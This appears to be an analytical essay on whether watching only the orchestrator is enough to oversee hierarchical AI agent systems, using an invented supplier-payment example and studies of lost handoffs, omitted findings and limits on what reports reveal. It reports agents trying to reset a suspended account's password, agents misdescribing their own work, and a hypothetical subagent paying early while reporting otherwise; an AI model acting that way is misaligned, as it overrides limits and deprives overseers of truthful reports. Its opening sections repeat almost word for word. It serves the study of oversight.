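# Is supervising the orchestrator enough to oversee a hierarchical agent system?

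## What an orchestrator does, and why watching it might seem enough

A hierarchical agent system is a group of AI agents, organized as a tree, that divide a task among themselves. An agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a folder of files or a bank's payment portal. When the model requests a tool call, ordinary software called the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. The harness also builds each model's context and carries messages between agents. The orchestrator is the agent at the root of the tree. It receives the user's request, splits it into parts, delegates them to other agents, called subagents, and assembles the result.

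Programmers now use such systems routinely. Willison (2026), in a blog post from March, noted that coding agents widely support subagents, and *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that do. A single run can be very large. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figures for its Kimi K2.6 system: up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps. Nobody reads all of that as it happens, so it is tempting to watch one agent instead. Whether that is enough depends on what an overseer needs to achieve. The overseer is a human or program outside the task that watches the system and can stop it. (Some papers call the orchestrator a "supervisor", which invites confusion. The orchestrator is part of what the overseer watches.)

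### From request to result

In an invented example, a finance manager asks an orchestrator to prepare this month's supplier payments from forty invoices in a shared folder, and tells it to pay nothing until the manager approves. That last instruction is a constraint, a limit on how the system may carry out the task. The orchestrator splits the work among three subagents. One reads the invoices and lists what the company owes, another looks up each supplier's bank details, and a third, the banking subagent, enters the batch in the bank's portal. Each receives its part in a message, called the handoff, and sends back a report. All three are leaves, meaning subagents that act through tools and delegate nothing further. Only the banking subagent has a tool that can move money, and the manager has never messaged it directly.

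*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes in full an older Microsoft research system with an orchestrator and four subagents: WebSurfer drives a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which contains no language model, runs them. When a request arrives, the orchestrator fills in a "task ledger" with the facts it was given, facts to look up, facts to derive and educated guesses. It uses the ledger and a short description of each subagent to write a plan in plain language. Then it enters a loop and answers five questions on every turn: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent goes next, and what instruction to give that agent.

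The answer to the last question is the handoff. WebSurfer turns each handoff into a single browser action, such as a click or a search, and reports back with a screenshot and a written description. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the person who knows what to do cannot touch the screen. If the work stalls more than twice, the orchestrator leaves the loop, writes down what may have gone wrong, revises the plan and starts again with every agent's context cleared. At the end, the orchestrator reviews the full transcript and gives its answer.

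That was the state of things in 2024, with models far weaker than today's. Subagents in current products share much less information than Magentic-One's did, which matters for oversight. In Magentic-One, according to *AgentX* (2025), every agent received the fact sheet and the plan, and agents passed on their reflections on tool outputs instead of their whole contexts. In Anthropic's agent software, according to the developer documentation *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context. It gets its own standing instructions, its tools, usually the project's instruction file, and the text of the handoff, but not the user's conversation or the orchestrator's earlier tool results. Its tool calls stay inside its context, and only its final message returns to the orchestrator, which may summarize that message again for the user. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that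 starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

The tree can also be deeper than in the payment example. By default, Claude Code lets subagents spawn their own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Subagents*, gives a default of one layer. In Codex, the orchestrator waits for all the results it requested, then returns a single consolidated response.

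Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, wrote the arrangement down as a formula, and it is worth having because it shows exactly where information can enter. They define any agent as a tuple

Φ = (I, C, T, M),

where I is the instruction, C the context that the orchestrator selects for it, T the set of tools and M the model. The orchestrator in their system has two possible actions, Delegate(Φ) and Finish(y), where y is the final answer. It never touches the outside world itself. A subagent works only from I and C and can use only the tools in T, and it returns a short summary, any files it produced, and error messages if it failed. Put the payment task into this form and the manager's rule has two places to live. If "pay nothing before I approve" is in neither the I nor the C of the banking subagent, that subagent does not have it.

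### What counts as supervising, and for what purpose

People use "supervising the orchestrator" to mean at least three practices. The lightest is to read the orchestrator's final answer. In the payment case, the manager sees a message like "forty payments ready for your approval", with a total, and uses it to decide whether to approve them.

A more demanding overseer reads the orchestrator's whole transcript, including every handoff and report, and can check whether the approval rule appears in the instruction to the banking subagent. But the transcript contains less than the trace, which is the full record of the run, with every agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Zhang models a trace as a graph of events: orchestrator decisions, the creation of subagents, messages, tool calls, returned summaries and the steps that combine them. Where subagents return only their final messages,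 the orchestrator's transcript doesn't include their tool calls.

The strictest practice is for the overseer to approve each delegation before the subagent starts work. This is easier in some designs than in others. In *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model first produces a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and a conventional scheduler then executes it, so the overseer can review the whole division of labour before any subtask begins. Magentic-One doesn't allow this, because its orchestrator writes each instruction after the previous report comes in. It does have a plan, but neither the orchestrator nor the subagents have to follow it, so approving the plan would not determine what the subagents are told to do.

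Which of these practices is enough depends on the purpose, and people tend to conflate three purposes. The first is a correct result, with the right amounts going to the right accounts. The second is respect for the user's constraints. The third is being able to establish afterwards who did what, for instance which subagent supplied a wrong account number and from which document. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between authorisation, which requires each agent to act with a mandate from whoever it works for, and oversight, which requires that responsible humans can interpret what agents do and intervene.

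A system can meet one of the three purposes and fail another. It could pay all forty invoices correctly but do so an hour before the manager approves them, violating the approval requirement. It could wait for approval as required, but the batch could contain a wrong account number. It could also get everything right but leave nobody able to explain how, because no one kept the subagent's record of the relevant steps. Claude Code, for example, stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, which it deletes after 30 days by default.

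### The case for the top

A serious case for watching only the orchestrator starts with the system's tree structure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this structure as hub-and-spoke, with one point of control that delegates tasks, then collects and integrates the results. In a strict version such as AORCHESTRA, every action in the outside world traces back to a delegation that the orchestrator issued. The orchestrator's transcript therefore shows the delegation behind every action, far more than any other agent's transcript does, even if it doesn't show all the effects.

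The orchestrator also has the widest view. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent designs, lists this global view and a clear chain of command among the merits of tree-shaped systems. OpenAI describes the main conversation as the place where the user defines requirements, constraints and decisions. I find this the most persuasive part of the case. In the payment task, someone who watches only the banking subagent sees a request to release forty payments and cannot tell whether it is forbidden.

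## What an orchestrator does, and why watching it might seem enough

A hierarchical agent system is a tree of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. Each agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a folder of files or a bank's payment portal. When the model requests a tool call, ordinary software called the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. The harness also builds the rest of each model's context and carries messages between agents. The orchestrator, at the root of the tree, receives the user's request, splits it into parts, delegates them to subagents and assembles the result.

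Programmers now use such systems routinely. Willison (2026), in a blog post from March, noted that coding agents widely support subagents, and *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that do. A single run can be very large. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figures for its Kimi K2.6 system: up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps. Nobody reads all of that as it happens, so it is tempting to watch one agent instead. The question is whether an overseer who does so can keep the whole tree correct and within the user's limits. An overseer is a human or program outside the task that watches the system and can stop it. (Some papers call the orchestrator a "supervisor", which invites confusion. The orchestrator is part of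 what the overseer watches.)

### From request to result

In an invented example, a finance manager asks an orchestrator to prepare this month's supplier payments from forty invoices in a shared folder, and adds, "Pay nothing before I approve." That last instruction is a constraint, a limit on how the system may carry out the task. The orchestrator splits the work among three subagents. One reads the invoices and lists what the company owes, another looks up each supplier's bank details, and the third, the banking subagent, enters the batch in the bank's portal. Each receives its part in a message, called the handoff, and sends back a report. All three are leaves, meaning subagents that act through tools and delegate nothing further. Only the banking subagent has a tool that can move money, and the manager has never communicated with it directly.

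Such a run is easiest to follow in *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which describes an older Microsoft research system in full. The system has an orchestrator and four subagents: WebSurfer drives a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which contains no language model, runs them. When a request arrives, the orchestrator fills in a "task ledger" with the facts in the request, facts to look up, facts to derive and some educated guesses. It uses the ledger and a description of each subagent to write a plan in plain language. Then it enters a loop and answers five questions on every turn: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent goes next, and what instruction to give that agent.

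The answer to the last question is the handoff. WebSurfer turns each handoff into a single browser action, such as a click or a search, and reports back with a screenshot and a written description. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the person who knows what to do cannot touch the screen. If the work stalls more than twice, the orchestrator leaves the loop, writes down what may have gone wrong and revises the plan. Every agent then clears its context, and the work starts again. At the end, the orchestrator reviews the full transcript and gives its answer.

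That was in 2024, with models far weaker than today's. Magentic-One's subagents also shared more information than subagents in current products do, which matters for oversight. According to *AgentX* (2025), which traces the system's execution flow, every agent received the fact sheet and the plan, and agents passed on their reflections on tool outputs instead of their whole contexts. By contrast, an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's agent software starts with a fresh context, according to the developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*. It gets its own standing instructions, its tools, the text of the handoff and usually the project's instruction file, but not the user's conversation or the orchestrator's earlier tool results. Its tool calls stay inside its own context, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator, which may summarize that message for the user. The exception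 is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

The tree can also be deeper than the payment example suggests. By default, Claude Code lets subagents spawn their own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation for Codex lists a default of one layer. In Codex, the orchestrator waits for all the results it requested, then returns a single consolidated response.

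Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, wrote the arrangement down as a formula, which is useful because it shows exactly where information can enter. They define any agent as a tuple

Φ = (I, C, T, M),

where I is the instruction, C the context that the orchestrator selects for it, T the set of tools and M the model. The orchestrator in their system has two possible actions, Delegate(Φ) and Finish(y), where y is the final answer. It never touches the outside world itself. A subagent works only from I and C and can use only the tools in T. It typically returns a short summary, any files it produced, and error messages if it failed. Put the payment task into this form and the manager's rule has two places to live. If "pay nothing before I approve" is in neither the I nor the C of the banking subagent, that subagent does not have it.

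### What counts as supervising, and for what purpose

"Supervising the orchestrator" can mean at least three practices. The least demanding is to read the orchestrator's final answer. In the payment case, the manager sees something like "forty payments ready for your approval", with a total, and decides on that basis.

A more demanding overseer reads the orchestrator's whole transcript, including every handoff and report, and can check whether the instruction to the banking subagent includes the approval rule. But the transcript contains less than the trace, which is the full record of the run with every agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Zhang models a trace as a graph of events: orchestrator decisions, the creation of subagents, messages, tool calls, returned summaries and the steps that combine them. If subagents return only their final messages, the orchestrator's transcript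 doesn't include their tool calls.

Under the strictest practice, no subagent starts until the overseer has approved its handoff. This is easier in some designs than in others. In *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model first produces a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and a conventional scheduler then executes it, so an overseer can review the whole division of labour before any subtask begins. Magentic-One offers no such opportunity, because its orchestrator writes each instruction after the previous report comes in. There is a plan, but neither the orchestrator nor the subagents have to follow it, so approving it would not determine what the subagents are told to do.

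Whether watching the orchestrator is enough also depends on the purpose of oversight. The purpose may be to ensure a correct result, such as the right amounts going to the right accounts, or to ensure that the agents respect the user's constraints. It may also be to establish afterwards who did what, for instance which subagent supplied a wrong account number and from which document. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between authorisation, which requires each agent to act with a mandate from whoever it works for, and oversight, which requires that responsible humans can interpret what agents do and intervene.

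The system can easily serve one of these purposes and fail another. It could pay all forty invoices correctly but violate the approval requirement by paying them an hour before the manager approves them. It could wait for approval as required, but of a batch with a wrong account number in it. Or it could get everything right and leave nobody able to say how, because no one kept a record of the relevant steps. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a file separate from the main conversation, but deletes that file after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

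### The case for the top

There is a serious case for watching only the orchestrator, and it starts from the shape of the hierarchy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which a single point of control delegates tasks, then collects and integrates the results. In a strict version such as AORCHESTRA, every action in the outside world traces back to a delegation by the orchestrator. The orchestrator's transcript may be a poor record of what those actions did, but it contains the delegation behind every one of them, and no subagent's transcript comes close to that coverage.

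The orchestrator also has the widest view of the task. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent designs, lists this as an advantage of tree-shaped systems, along with a clear chain of command. OpenAI describes the main conversation as the place where the user defines requirements, constraints and decisions. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case for watching the orchestrator, because someone who watches only the banking subagent sees a request to release forty payments and cannot tell whether the manager has forbidden it.

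Another reason to watch the orchestrator is its influence over the other agents. Reid and colleagues point out that if it splits a task badly or picks the wrong subagent, the failure affects every agent downstream, and the subagents generally cannot see enough of the task to notice. Magentic-One offers some evidence of how much the orchestrator matters. When Fourney and colleagues replaced its orchestrator with a simple one that only chose the next speaker, performance on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, fell by 31%. But removing a single subagent lowered it by between 21% and 39%, so the experiment gives little reason to think the orchestrator matters more than the subagents. It also measures the effect of missing abilities rather than the spread of mistakes.

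In human institutions, too, a director watches the head of a department and leaves the clerks to the head. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) traces this pattern to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation to someone who knows more than the person in charge. The theory's standard tools are a list of authorised actions, a duty to report, and constraints that make deviations detectable. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) similarly concludes, from an engineering perspective, that hierarchical supervision seems to fit existing governance best among the common ways to coordinate agents, because it "localizes responsibility and makes oversight tractable". The analogy is imperfect because people who delegate convey many of their reasons through conversation and shared habits. A new clerk told to "enter the supplier payments",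 for example, would probably ask who signs them off. With AI agents, somebody has to make those reasons explicit beforehand.

Supervision from the top can work on hard problems. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026), an orchestrator and its subagents translated a theorem of quantum physics into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The physicists reviewed a readable "blueprint" of the argument in six rounds, rather than auditing the proofs, and sent their findings to the orchestrator, which dispatched subagents to make the repairs. In one early version, the agents had added an assumption that restricted the theorem to a much smaller class of cases than intended. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid. Only a reader who knew what the theorem was supposed to be could see the problem, and that kind of knowledge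 is found at the top of the hierarchy.

This was easier than paying suppliers for two reasons. First, the blueprint linked each statement to the underlying code, so the reviewers didn't have to rely only on the orchestrator's account, though several reviews found that the prose no longer matched what the code proved. Second, the mistake was reversible. Fixing it took a lot of work because many later results rested on the unwanted assumption, but the agents could rebuild those results.

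An orchestrator can have a view of the whole task but know little about how each part was done. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* gives the example of an orchestrator that delegates a financial risk assessment and gets back a summary reading "Low Risk". Current protocols give the orchestrator no built-in way to demand proof of which data the subagent analysed. An overseer who reads the orchestrator's transcript sees the same summary and learns no more about the assessment.

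### Five premises

So the claim that supervising the orchestrator is enough rests on assumptions about what happens below it. Spelled out, there are five.

1. **Instructions and findings cross handoffs intact.** The invoice subagent is supposed to leave out disputed invoices, and its handoff tells it so. When it finds two of them, its report names them.
2. **The user's constraints cross too.** This needs its own premise because a handoff can describe a subtask perfectly and omit the constraint. "Enter these forty payments in the portal and complete the batch" is a clear instruction, and experimenters can measure how often the missing half goes missing.
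3. **Some agent corrects the errors made below, or they become visible at the top.** Suppose the second subagent copies an account number from an old letter. Either a later step replaces it or something in the reports gives it away.
4. **Someone acts on visible signs of trouble.** A report that mentions two different account numbers for one supplier helps only if the orchestrator or the overseer does something about it.
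5. **They act before irreversible harm.** Fourney and colleagues already advised that agents pause for human input before costly or irreversible steps, and they had reason to. After a configuration error kept their agents out of a test website, the agents retried until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password.

If the first two premises hold, the orchestrator's transcript is a fair guide to what the subagents are doing. The other three deal with whatever goes wrong anyway. The argument can therefore still hold when one premise fails. For example, if a handoff omits the approval rule, an overseer who approves delegations may notice and restore it. A failure that gets past every stage is more damaging. Suppose the handoff omits the rule, and the banking subagent releases the money and reports "batch submitted". The orchestrator passes that on to a manager, who takes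 it to mean "submitted for approval".

How much each premise matters depends on the supervision practice and its purpose. A manager who reads only the final answer relies on all five. Approving delegations removes some of the reliance on the second premise, at least for the first layer of subagents, but does little about a payment that a subagent makes on its own initiative after a harmless-looking handoff. The fourth and fifth premises hardly matter for working out afterwards who did what, since an investigator can arrive late. But the investigator needs a record of where the account number came from, and the orchestrator has one only if a subagent put it in a report.

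## What is lost between an orchestrator and its subagents

The premise that instructions and findings are passed on intact can fail in both directions. When delegating, the orchestrator may leave out something the subagent needs (a lost instruction) or add something false (a distorted instruction). When reporting back, the subagent may leave out something important it learned (an omitted finding).

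An orchestrator can fail to pass on a detail that its subagent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4.8 that needed a program to review contracts. The orchestrator's own instructions said that each contract would arrive in a field named `file_data`, but it told the coding subagent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for the text under three other names, so the finished program never read a contract.

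*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two examples. Asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, a GPT-5 orchestrator told its subagent to find the year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but the user got the wrong date for the book. In another run, the orchestrator sent a subagent to the World Bank's website for growth figures. The site blocked automated visitors, the subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason.

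These failures leave different evidence behind. If an instruction is lost or distorted, the orchestrator's transcript holds both what the orchestrator had and what it wrote, so a careful overseer could compare the two. An omitted finding leaves nothing in that transcript to compare. (A user's constraints can also go missing on the way down, but the evidence here concerns the content of the task.)

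### Looking up facts through a subagent

Stojanovska and colleagues measured how delegation affects accuracy on a simple task by comparing four configurations. In the first, a model answered from memory. In the second, a single agent searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to send each question to a subagent that could search. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory, and did so for 21% of items. The orchestrator and subagent were always the same model. As in Anthropic's agent software, subagents returned only their final answers.

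The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen3 model. They looked up the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. Every dataset had an older part, with facts from before the models' training data ended, and a recent part from 2025 or 2026. The recent part is the better test of premise 1, because the models have almost no relevant knowledge from training to use if information fails to pass between the orchestrator and its subagents. Average accuracy was as follows.

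| Configuration | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

So forced delegation did not lower accuracy on average for older facts, but lowered it by nine percentage points for recent ones. The effect varied widely between models and conditions. GPT-5's accuracy on growth rates for 2025 fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 under forced delegation, while Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions, once by 25 points. Some of the recent sets are also small, with 20 prompts about books and 12 about laureates.

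Lost information may explain only part of the gap, because the search limits also differed. For five books, the single agent could make ten searches, while the orchestrator could call ten subagents with two searches each. The delegated system had more searches in total, but the single agent could use eight of its ten on one obscure title. A subagent had to stop after two, and the search continued only if the orchestrator called another.

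Distorted instructions account for at least some of it. Orchestrators tended to add detail. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate a question about an older book, it usually specified what kind of work the title was, and 93% of those additions were right, compared with 6% for books from 2026. The prompts partly invited this, since they listed titles after the words "Determine the release year for each of the following". A single GPT-5 agent given the same prompts also sometimes guessed wrong, but it had its guess and the search results in one context and could notice the mismatch. A subagent cannot tell which words in a handoff came from the user and which the orchestrator added.

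GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, asked its subagent for the year of "the most notable film or short film" titled *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer. Banning orchestrators from adding details to requests would also exclude helpful ones. For another title, *Sebring*, the orchestrator supplied the right author from memory, which helped the subagent find the right book.

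The evidence on omitted findings is less clear. Websites refused 13% of the single agents' page visits and 17% of those under forced delegation. After a refusal, single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, against 54% for forced delegation. These were not the same items, so the comparison is only suggestive. Stojanovska and colleagues then told subagents to report every page they could not open. On recent growth rates under forced delegation, GPT-5's score rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89, and gpt-oss's score fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Either unreported failures were not the main problem, or the orchestrators made poor use of the reports.

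An orchestrator can also receive a correct answer and not accept it. In one case, a subagent running gpt-oss correctly dated *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. They repeated the question much more often, doing so after 8.8% of correct answers about recent facts. A date without supporting evidence gives an orchestrator little reason to accept it, so asking again is sensible, if wasteful.

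All of this concerns independent factual questions and models from 2025. Real tasks have parts that depend on each other, which probably makes a poor handoff more harmful, but newer models may write better handoffs.

### Handoffs from newer models

Srivastava and colleagues had AI models build business software for simulated customers. An orchestrator interviewed the customer and then delegated the coding to a subagent, which saw only what the orchestrator wrote. The researchers tracked the name of the attachment field because it is easy to check whether a name appears in a text. In 29 of 292 builds by seven models (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name but never passed it on.

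Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never made this mistake in the 18 builds each that involved attachments. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made it in 4 of 18, and gpt-oss-120b made it in 8. The layout of the task also mattered. Contract review, the task in the opening example, accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, while a comparable task whose specification had a separate section on the interface accounted for one. On contract review, the builds that lost the field scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

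Losing a field name is easy to prevent. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the interface specification as a file, so that no model has to paraphrase it. The orchestrator in the physics project by Lu and colleagues could already attach background files to a handoff, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples.

How much else is lost is less clear. Opus 5's best score was 59.1 in Claude Code, where the same agent reads the specification and writes the code, and 55.7 in the divided system. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the divided system was losing other context. But Claude Code used two to three times as many tokens. When the two used about the same number, the divided system scored higher, 55.7 to 51.7. These results don't clearly show that the handoff did any net harm for Opus 5, the strongest model in the study.

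*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested only the handoffs. It gave 33 models a list of subagent roles and between 7 and 13 pieces of information, and asked them to decide which roles needed which pieces. An answer passed only if every role received exactly what it needed. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%. Many answers failed because they gave a subagent too much information, so the low pass rates are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they seem.

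Models often withheld the shared background of the task from roles that needed it. Across ten ways of arranging the team, they left it out for 12% to 39% of the roles that did the work and for 17% to 45% of the roles that reviewed it. Reviewers missed out more often than workers in nine of the ten arrangements. This weakens the case for relying on reviewing subagents to catch mistakes, because a reviewer without the background can check whether the work is tidy but has trouble checking whether it is what the user wanted. However, Sun and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves and did not run the subagents to see how the omissions would have affected the results.

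Developers ran into vague handoffs well before researchers counted them. In June 2025, Anthropic described its research system, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search the web. In one of its examples, retold in ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, subagents duplicated one another's work and left gaps after a loosely worded request to research a semiconductor shortage. Anthropic says each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries (quoted in Willison, 2025).

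Teaching slides from UT Austin illustrate this with a bad handoff and a good one. In the bad one, the orchestrator asks subagents to find out "what matters" and to be thorough. In the good one, it asks for the measured costs of agent teams from official Anthropic sources, in at most five claims, each with its address and the exact supporting passage. Requiring the passage is the valuable part for an overseer because it improves the report as well as the handoff, giving the orchestrator evidence to check each claim against.

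Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, at first drew the opposite lesson. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with its co-founder Walden Yan, compares delegation to a game of telephone. In the company's stock example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one subagent misreads its part and builds a background that belongs in Super Mario Bros. Cognition recommended sharing full traces instead of single messages, according to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*. It has since softened its position and, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), now allows additional agents to research or review as long as only one agent writes. Companies with opposite commercial instincts agree that handoffs go wrong, but none of these accounts measures how often.

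### Counting communication failures

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of three, five or seven open-weight models working on questions from finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other fields. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. A language model labelled what had gone wrong in each, and its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well. Most runs received several labels.

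| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% |
| Coordination | 53.0% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 44.5% |
| Reasoning and understanding of the task | 43.3% |
| Communication and deliberation | 14.2% |

The label closest to an omitted finding, "poor information sharing", applies to 29 runs, less than 1%. This is weak evidence that agents seldom keep things from each other, because these agents, unlike subagents that write their own reports, had few chances to withhold anything. Most of the runs were debates among equals, and after the first round the harness showed every agent the others' answers, explanations and confidence.

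Two other labels are more relevant to the problem. In 393 runs (12%), the division of roles or access left agents without information or badly coordinated. In 300 (9%), agents either ignored a relevant tool result or failed to share it, but the label does not separate the two. Communication failures were also more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%), but Pitre and colleagues used different labelling prompts for the two groups and caution against drawing strong conclusions from such differences. Overall, their corpus is weak evidence for or against premise 1. Its main finding is about groups that had the correction available and did not use it.

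*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers a more suitable case, agents that each hold private information, and lists 20 ways in which they fail. In one, an agent declares a document unavailable without having contacted the agent that has it. In another, an agent treats another agent's report of evidence as the evidence itself. An overseer who reads only the orchestrator's transcript always risks making the second mistake.

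### How much a report can reveal

Sometimes a subagent's report never reaches the orchestrator. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a GPT-5 system that dispatched 9,016 subagent tasks to answer hard search questions. About 7% of the tasks ended in an error, and another 5.5% were still running when the orchestrator gave its final answer. Accuracy was 76.0% on questions where no subagent failed and 47.7% on questions where at least five did, though harder questions probably also need more subagents and therefore have more failures.

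A false report is harder to notice than a missing one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, found 679 complaints (10.3% of the total) in which an agent had misdescribed its own actions. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files untouched after claiming otherwise. These agents were reporting to people, but an orchestrator that receives a false report is in much the same position.

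The structure behind the problem can be written in one line. *RobotUse* (2026), which describes an orchestrator and subagents that control a robot, defines the orchestrator's record after subtask *i* as

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(hᵢ)).

Here Hᵢ is the orchestrator's history so far, gᵢ is the handoff, hᵢ is everything that happened in the subagent's context, and ⊕ means "append". The function ρ turns hᵢ into a report, and the orchestrator never receives anything that ρ leaves out.

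Information theory puts a limit on what anyone can recover afterwards. Let X be what the subagent did, R its report and M the overseer's verdict. If the overseer learns of X only through R, then

I(X;M) ≤ I(X;R).

This is the data-processing inequality. I(X;R), the mutual information between X and R, is the average number of bits by which reading the report reduces uncertainty about what the subagent did. It is zero if the report would read the same whatever happened. The proof is short. The information that R and M together give about X can be split in two ways:

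I(X;R) + I(X;M|R) = I(X;M) + I(X;R|M).

The bar means "given". Once the report is fixed, the verdict is independent of X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the banking subagent from the payment example runs 100 times, waiting for approval in 50 runs and paying early in the other 50. When it waits, it always reports "awaiting approval". When it pays early, it reports "batch paid" in 25 runs and "awaiting approval" in the other 25. The overseer therefore receives 25 reports of "batch paid", all from early payments, and 75 of "awaiting approval", of which 25 are false.

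Before reading the report, the overseer has exactly one bit of uncertainty about whether the batch was paid early. A report of "batch paid" removes all of it, while "awaiting approval" leaves a one-in-three chance of early payment, or about 0.918 bits. Three-quarters of reports are "awaiting approval", so on average 0.75 × 0.918 ≈ 0.69 bits remain. The report therefore carries about 0.31 bits, and no verdict based on it can carry more. The overseer can catch 25 of the 50 early payments without a false alarm, but catching the other 25 means flagging every report of "awaiting approval", including the 50 true ones. A more intelligent overseer does no better, because the true and false reports are identical.

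The inequality means that good supervision at the top cannot make up for bad reports from below. It does not imply that reports are poor, since one reliable sentence about whether money has moved would carry the full bit of information.

Information can also be lost at every layer. If the orchestrator summarises a subagent's report before the overseer sees it, the summary can at best preserve what the report contained, and a three-layer tree repeats this step. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives an idea of how large the loss could be. It compared two setups in small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, a single agent had eight lives and a complete memory. In the other, eight agents played in sequence with one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Depending on the model, the notes failed to pass on between 19% and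 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

Most of that loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the stronger models, in the worlds where the loss was largest. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little. Liu's explanation is that a note can hold only what its writer has worked out. Subagents face a similar difficulty, although they work in a tree and these writers worked in a sequence. The subagent that looks up bank details may notice that a supplier has two account numbers and not report it, because it has never seen the invoice that would show why this matters.

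The limit no longer applies once the overseer has another source of information about X. One source is the trace, provided that the harness records the tool calls, not the subagent. The trace then shows the early payment regardless of what is in the report. Another is an independent check, such as the bank's own list of payments. If W is the result of that check, the ceiling rises from I(X;R) to I(X;R,W), which in the example is the whole bit. Asking the subagent a follow-up question is less useful because the answer only makes the report longer. Reading the handoff helps somewhat. Before any report arrives, an overseer who has seen the words "complete the batch" should already expect a payment, and the inequality then limits only what the report can add to that expectation.

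More access can use up the orchestrator's context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer recalls a casual request to "check on the agents", which pulled a subagent's raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context. Stojanovska and colleagues point out that sending complete traces upwards would undo the saving in context that makes delegation attractive. But the overseer can read the trace separately, without loading it into the orchestrator's context. Some questions also don't require the trace. For example, the manager needs only the bank's list of payments to find out whether the banking subagent has paid anyone early.

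## Whether the user's constraints survive delegation

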